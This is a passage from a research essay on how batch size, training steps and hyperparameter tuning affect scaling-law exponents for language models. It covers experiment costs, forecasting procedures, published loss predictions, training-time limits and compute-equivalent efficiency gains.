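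Porian and colleagues' public sweep varies β2, but it uses 20 tokens per parameter throughout, so D and N grow together. They read losses at smaller budgets from the training curves, starting at 2 tokens per parameter, which gives each model a tenfold range of budgets at several batch sizes. Some runs may have repeated their data up to ten times because of a software problem, which is another reason to treat the slopes as preliminary.

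lucaslingle's table of tuned losses allows a quick estimate of the tuned exponent. It covers five model sizes at four budgets, each double the last, from 128 million to 1 billion tokens. Dividing the first drop in loss by the third removes the floor and gives 2^(2β). For models from 46 million to 2.9 billion parameters, the resulting exponents are 0.28, 0.27, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20. Noise of 0.005 nats would give each exponent a standard error of about 0.04, so the decline with model size is only suggestive. If it is real, the data exponent depends on model size, as in Videau and colleagues' results.

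When the same calculation is applied to the runs in "Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?", the exponent depends strongly on the token range. For the four main model sizes, it is between 0.59 and 0.69 from 8 to 134 million tokens, but between 0.19 and 0.45 from 34 to 537 million. Part of this spread is noise, because each run has only one seed, but the exponent falls for every model size, so a floor plus a single power law probably doesn't describe the whole range.

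### What the full experiment would cost

Training each of the 75 cells once would take 1.2 × 10^22 floating-point operations. Testing every combination of five learning rates, three values of β2 and three of weight decay would take 45 runs per cell, or 5.5 × 10^23 operations in total, nearly as many as training Chinchilla took.

Most of that compute goes to the two largest budgets, which use 90 percent of the tokens. A plan that needs less compute would run all 45 combinations only at the three smallest budgets and use the results to predict the best settings for the other two. Each cell at those two budgets would then need seven runs. One would use the predicted settings, and the other six would each move one setting a step up or down. If the prediction isn't the best of the seven, the experimenter extends the range.

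| Part of the experiment | Runs | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full tuning at the three smallest budgets | 2,025 | 5.4 × 10^22 |
| Seven settings per cell at the two largest budgets | 210 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| Two more seeds for every cell | 150 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Total | 2,385 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

Porian and colleagues used 3.03 × 10^21 operations and 22,300 hours on Nvidia A100 processors for their whole study. At that rate, this experiment would take about 1.1 million A100 hours, a similar number to the nearly one million H800 hours used for Step Law.

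Restricting the larger models to the smaller budgets would save much more compute. Videau and colleagues found that their law stayed accurate when they fitted it only to small models on many budgets and larger models on small budgets. In this experiment, the 100-million-parameter model would cover the full grid, while the two larger models would use only the three smallest budgets and seven settings per cell. Total compute would fall to about 2.1 × 10^22 operations, or 155,000 A100 hours. But only the smallest model would provide a test of the slope over the full hundredfold range.

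An algorithm could also choose the runs one at a time. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) keep several plausible fits of a scaling law and pick the next run by how much it should reduce uncertainty about large-scale predictions, relative to the compute it needs. On the Step Law runs, the method found a low-loss combination of learning rate and batch size for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, using 1 percent of the original compute. A new adaptation would replace the plausible fits with the level, slope and path models, which would direct compute to the runs where the three models' predictions differ most.

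### How to read the result

Testing the envelope claim requires the second recipe. A cap on steps takes the least compute because it requires no new training. The experimenter ignores all runs above the cap and takes the lowest remaining loss at each budget. In the simulated grid, a cap of 33,333 steps makes no difference up to 20 billion tokens, but it raises the best loss by 0.018 nats at 63 billion and by 0.050 at 200 billion. Testing a different schedule or optimizer requires repeating the tuning and the runs.

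| Result at the held-out budget | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The level model predicts best, and β₁ is close to zero | The coefficient claim |
| All batch sizes reach the same loss after tuning | None: batch size changes neither level nor slope |
| The slope model predicts best, and the fixed-batch curves stay straight with a shared floor | The fixed-batch claim, over the whole range |
| The path model or its coupled version predicts best, and the fixed-batch curves bend | The fixed-batch claim for local slopes, with a single tuned exponent |
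| The tuned exponent differs between two recipes, and every best setting without a deliberate cap is inside its range | The envelope claim |
| Two recipes have the same tuned exponent but different losses | The coefficient claim, for tuned runs |
| The best model changes with the floor or the functional form | No claim yet: the experiment needs larger budgets or less noise |

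## How should forecasts allow for this dependence?

Forecasters use loss exponents to predict the loss of a planned training run, the best model size for a compute budget, the returns to further compute, and the compute that a better method saves. Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before a run of 10^23 operations (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Under Liu and Gore's law, the best model size grows as C^(1/2), where C is compute, and the returns to compute scale as C^(−1/6). In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, Magic, a company that builds coding models, uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute its new recipe saves.

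Other forecasts extrapolate a measure of capability directly, such as the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. These forecasts don't use a loss exponent, but the exponent can still affect them indirectly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many capability forecasts assume training efficiency improves smoothly every year, whatever the compute budget. That assumption fails if better methods change the exponent.

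### How an error in the exponent grows

When compute grows by a factor r, the reducible loss falls to r^(−s) times its starting value, where s is the compute exponent. Kaplan and colleagues give an exponent of 0.050 with a correction for batch size and 0.057 without it. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the reducible loss would fall to 71 percent of its starting value with the corrected exponent and 67 percent with the uncorrected one. With the corrected exponent, reaching 67 percent would take about 2,600 times the starting compute instead of 1,000 times.

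More generally, when a forecast extrapolates by a factor of r, an error of δ in the exponent s changes the predicted reducible loss by a fraction of about δ × ln r and the estimated compute for a target loss by a factor of r^(δ/s). If the true exponent is 0.178 and the fitted one is off by 0.01, then after a thousandfold increase the reducible loss is wrong by 7 percent and the compute estimate by a factor of 1.5. For a series that starts at 10 billion parameters, 7 percent of the remaining reducible loss is only 0.006 nats. A loss forecast can therefore look accurate even when the compute estimate from the same curve is poor.

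The best model size is more sensitive. Over the same thousandfold increase in compute, allocation exponents of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 make the best model 32, 155 and 437 times as large, and the token budget 32, 6.5 and 2.3 times as large. If the refitted Chinchilla law is right and the series starts with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, following the exponent of 0.73 raises the loss as much as dividing the compute by 2.3 would, and following 0.88 raises it as much as dividing the compute by 8.7.

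### A forecasting procedure

A forecast can allow for the training recipe in four steps:

1. State the scaling path behind the fitted exponent: the batch size, steps, learning rate, warmup and tokens per parameter at every budget.
2. Forecast along the path that the future run will follow. If the paths differ, correct the small runs or repeat them.
3. Vary the exponent, the floor and the functional form together, and keep every combination that fits the runs about equally well.
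4. Test the forecast on a run larger than any in the fit before extrapolating further.

How N and D vary across the runs matters even for a law with no batch-size term. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that fits become unstable when all the runs use one or a few ratios of tokens to parameters. At a fixed ratio, N and D grow together, and because α and β are nearly equal, the model-size and data terms shrink at almost the same rate. The runs therefore determine the sum of the two terms but only weakly constrain each term's share.

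For example, for a billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the refitted Chinchilla law gives a model-size term of 0.357 nats and a data term of 0.356. A fit that split the same total into 0.500 and 0.213 would describe a series of runs at that ratio almost as well. But at 200 tokens per parameter, the two fits predict reducible losses of 0.51 and 0.59 nats. Batch size and steps cause the same problem if every run follows one rule for M.

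The usual error bars don't cover these problems. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, find that standard least-squares intervals are too narrow beyond the compute range of the fit. Those intervals assume that the residuals are normally distributed and that the formula is correct, but the formula is itself uncertain. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that their Farseer law fits their data significantly better than the Chinchilla law does.

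### One forecast, with and without the steps

Suppose a developer wants to predict the loss of a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The developer trains models of 100 million, 316 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, all with a batch size of 2 million tokens. The largest of these runs uses one ten-thousandth of the target model's compute.

We generate the losses by assuming that the refitted Chinchilla law holds for runs that waste no tokens, and that Bergsma and colleagues' critical batch size determines the waste. The smallest run then reaches the same loss with 2 billion tokens as a small-batch run would with 0.76 billion. The target run would waste only about 4 percent of its tokens, so its true loss is close to 1.96 nats at either batch size.

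| Small runs and fit | Compute exponent | Floor | Predicted loss at 3.2 billion parameters | True loss at 3.2 billion | Predicted loss at 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batch, fitted floor | 0.237 | 1.968 | 2.322 | 2.308 | 2.037 |
| Fixed batch, correct floor | 0.206 | 1.817 | 2.291 | 2.308 | 1.931 |
| Batches that waste no tokens, fitted floor | 0.179 | 1.818 | 2.290 | 2.290 | 1.955 |

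Without the procedure, the developer would probably use the first row, which fits all three small runs exactly. Its forecast is 0.08 nats too high, and under the true law, reaching that loss would take only about a fourteenth of the planned compute. Even with the floor known, the second forecast is 0.025 nats too low, and reaching that loss would take about three times the planned compute.

For the held-out model with 3.2 billion parameters, the first forecast is 0.014 nats too high and the second is 0.018 nats too low. Differences of this size could be detected by carefully repeating the run. In the last row, the developer has repeated the small runs with suitable batch sizes, and the forecast is correct.

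The last row also needs an uncertainty range, because three runs are too few for an extrapolation this long. If the middle run were off by only 0.005 nats in either direction, the final forecast would move to 1.92 or 1.99 and the exponent to 0.169 or 0.189, and the floor would also change. The third step varies the exponent and floor together because holding the floor at 1.818 would give a much narrower range.

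### Published predictions of large runs

In *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2024) used small runs to predict the loss curve of a 33-billion-parameter model, accounting explicitly for batch size. They first estimated the effect of model size from models with at most 60 million parameters. They then trained a model of about 10 million parameters with 40 million tokens per batch, so large that a larger batch would save no steps, to get a loss curve free of gradient noise. Finally, they used the critical batch size to convert the number of noiseless steps into the number needed at the large model's actual batch size.

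The predicted curves closely matched the actual ones after warmup, which supports converting between batch sizes instead of assuming one fitted curve applies to all of them. But Su and colleagues also found that the constants changed significantly with context length, tokenizer and data, so a developer has to estimate them again for each setup.

Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one model in its Delphi series, describes a more precise test, in which Marin forecast the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter run of 10^23 operations in advance. The forecast used runs with at least 300 times less compute and came within 0.2 percent of the actual loss. Marin's training recipe adjusts the learning rate to the token budget, so that a hundredfold increase in tokens cuts the rate to a quarter, before other adjustments. The large run therefore followed a scaling rule that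 Marin had set beforehand.

If the refitted Chinchilla law roughly describes these models, an error of 0.2 percent of the loss is 0.004 nats, or 1.9 percent of the reducible loss. Over a 300-fold extrapolation, an exponent error of about 0.003 would cause an error that large. The result therefore tightly constrains the combined forecast, although errors in the exponent and the floor could partly cancel.

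The result Liang reports is harder to interpret. The model was a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token, and its final loss was below the predicted 2.252. A lower loss than predicted is still a forecasting error, and the size of the error matters more than its direction. Publishing the forecast before the run at least prevents the developer from choosing whichever fit best matches the result afterwards.

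Bu and colleagues also kept the training recipe consistent between the small runs and the large one in their two forecasts, which had final errors of at most 0.5 percent. This is evidence that forecasting works within a recipe, but not that the exponent would stay the same under a different batch-size rule.

### When batch size or training time reaches a limit

A larger batch lets more processors work at the same time, but training steps have to run one after another, and so do the layers within each step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate how large a three-month run can be under these constraints.

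Each training step passes forwards and backwards through the model, with two successive matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. They estimate that each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, however many processors are used. A model with 100 layers then needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step, which allows at most about 2.2 billion steps in three months. With 4 million tokens per batch and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10^31 operations. Compute grows as the square of the number of tokens when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, so doubling the batch size quadruples this limit.

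Efficiency falls much earlier, above about 2 × 10^28 operations, because processors are increasingly idle while data moves within and between them. This estimate assumes that the critical batch size grows as C^(1/6). If it grows as C^0.33, as DeepSeek's rule suggests, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^33, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic.

Measurements published since then mostly lie between these two assumptions. If the token budget grows as C^(1/2), Zhang and colleagues' critical batch size grows as C^0.235. The optimal batch size grows as C^0.19 under Bergsma and colleagues' rule and as C^0.29 under Step Law. The table shows the shortest possible training time with unlimited processors for four batch-size rules, using the 2024 paper's latency and its formula for the number of layers.

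| Batch-size rule | Steps for 10^31 operations | Shortest time for 10^29 operations | Shortest time for 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.2 million tokens | 1.4 billion | 22 days | 405 days |
| Growing as C^(1/6) | 77 million | 2.6 days | 23 days |
| Bergsma and colleagues' rule | 85 million | 3.2 days | 25 days |
| Step Law | 10 million | 0.6 days | 2.9 days |

All of these rules extrapolate far beyond the runs they are based on, and real training would take longer because of limited bandwidth. Still, the differences are large enough to affect a forecast. If the batch can't grow as the law assumes, the developer has to train for more steps, which takes longer, or train on fewer tokens.

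A fixed deadline limits the number of training steps. At that limit, the developer can use more tokens only by enlarging the batch, even if that wastes some of them. The forecast should then hold the number of steps fixed instead of following the tuned path.

Returns to compute are lower in this case even if the time exponent is fixed, as in Liu and Gore. They assume that the best learning rate grows as the square root of the batch size. With the number of steps K fixed, the summed learning rate T then grows as D^(1/2), so the time term falls as D^(−1/6) instead of D^(−1/3). With the best model size at each budget, the compute exponent drops from 1/6 to 1/9. After a thousandfold increase in compute, 46 percent of the reducible loss would remain instead of 32 percent. The drop in the exponent would be larger if the learning rate could not grow without making training unstable.

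Reusing data would not remove this limit. Liu and Gore describe pre-training as limited by steps rather than data, and suggest taking more steps on repeated data. That could help a developer who runs short of text, but the extra steps would still take time.

### Efficiency gains that grow with compute

Researchers measure a better training method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given loss. If the old and new methods have the same exponent and floor, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has a larger exponent, the gain grows as

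C^(1 − s_old/s_new)

where C is the compute that the old method uses. Ramani and Jain point out that forecasts calibrated on the old method would then underestimate the returns to scaling the new one.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences between transformers and LSTMs. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, then fitted a power law with a loss floor of 1.9 nats to the lowest losses. The compute exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. By the formula above, each thousandfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 7.

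The improvements made to transformers since 2017, by contrast, had little effect on the exponent. Reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule to older versions lowered it only to 0.089, and replacing AdamW with SGD also changed it little. Most single changes cut compute by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Together with the switch from LSTMs, they gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

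Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly the compute of notable models in 2023, and estimate a 3,360-fold total gain over an LSTM. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of their total, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the switch from Kaplan's allocation rule to Chinchilla's, two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

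The total is very sensitive to the exponents. Changing the gap between the exponents 0.093 and 0.067 by a quarter in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10^16 operations fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The statistical errors on the exponents are at most 0.001, far smaller than this 0.0065 change, but they don't include errors from tuning.

Batch size could cause such an error. The listed settings use batches of 128 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 16,000 tokens, at every model size. Extrapolating Step Law down to these budgets gives an optimal batch size of about 17,000 tokens for the smallest transformer but 87,000 for the largest. The fixed batch size may therefore make the transformer's slope too shallow. Its effect on the gap depends on whether it hurts LSTMs equally, which the experiments didn't test. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings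 could change the scaling relationship, and that researchers have tuned LSTMs far less than transformers at these scales.

The gain from Chinchilla's allocation rule grows with compute because the models chosen by the older rule get further from the best size, not because two architectures have different exponents. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations with the original Chinchilla constants. The same calculation gives 2.4 with Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants. At 10^25 operations, correcting the curve fit in this way reduces the estimated gain from 46 to 17.

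These results suggest that the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on whether training compute is growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the same work. As compute grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose by an estimated 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. A forecast of AI progress under a cap on training compute should therefore use the slower rate, although methods that work only at larger scales could make the past a poor guide.

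Researchers haven't settled which gains are fixed and which grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixtures of experts reduce the compute needed by a constant factor of two. Forethought cites two studies that estimate savings of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20, and both find that the saving grows with compute. A forecast should include both a constant and a growing gain, because the estimates differ on the saving's size as well as its growth.

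Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the reference method. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain about 63 percent in efficiency per year over an LSTM, even if nobody improves the method. The same series gains nothing over an ordinary transformer after the initial factor of two.

Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute. It then trained with ten times more compute, at a cost of about $4 million, and estimates that matching the result with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million. That estimate is an extrapolation, because it depends on the exponent of DeepSeek's curve beyond the model DeepSeek trained. Lowering the reducible loss by 10 percent takes 1.8 times the compute if the exponent is 0.178, but 3.2 times if it is 0.091. A match at a single loss isn't enough to tell whether the advantage will grow, shrink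 or stay the same.

### Does good tuning make the dependence negligible?

The case for ignoring the training recipe is strongest in forecasts about large developers, who tune batch size and learning rate carefully. If Liu and Gore are right, the recipe affects only the coefficients when it is tuned this well. Small errors in batch size also raise the loss only slightly. Under the three-term law, the three rules for growing the batch gave losses within 0.008 nats of each other.

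This argument is convincing for predicting the loss of the next model in a well-tuned series. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the Delphi forecast's 0.2 percent error in loss corresponds to an error of roughly 11 percent in compute. That is small compared with the other uncertainties in planning a run of 10^23 operations.

The argument is weaker when a developer switches optimizer, reaches the largest practical batch or shortens the schedule, because training no longer follows the recipe used to fit the exponent. Comparing methods also requires more precision than forecasting loss. A difference of 0.008 nats at 10^23 operations corresponds to about 20 percent of the compute, and many proposed improvements save no more than that.

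Su and colleagues make the related claim that batch size and schedule affect the speed of training but not the final loss, provided that the settings are reasonable and training continues to convergence. But compute-optimal runs stop well before convergence. In the refitted Chinchilla law, about half of these runs' reducible loss comes from the data term, the part that batch size and the number of steps affect.
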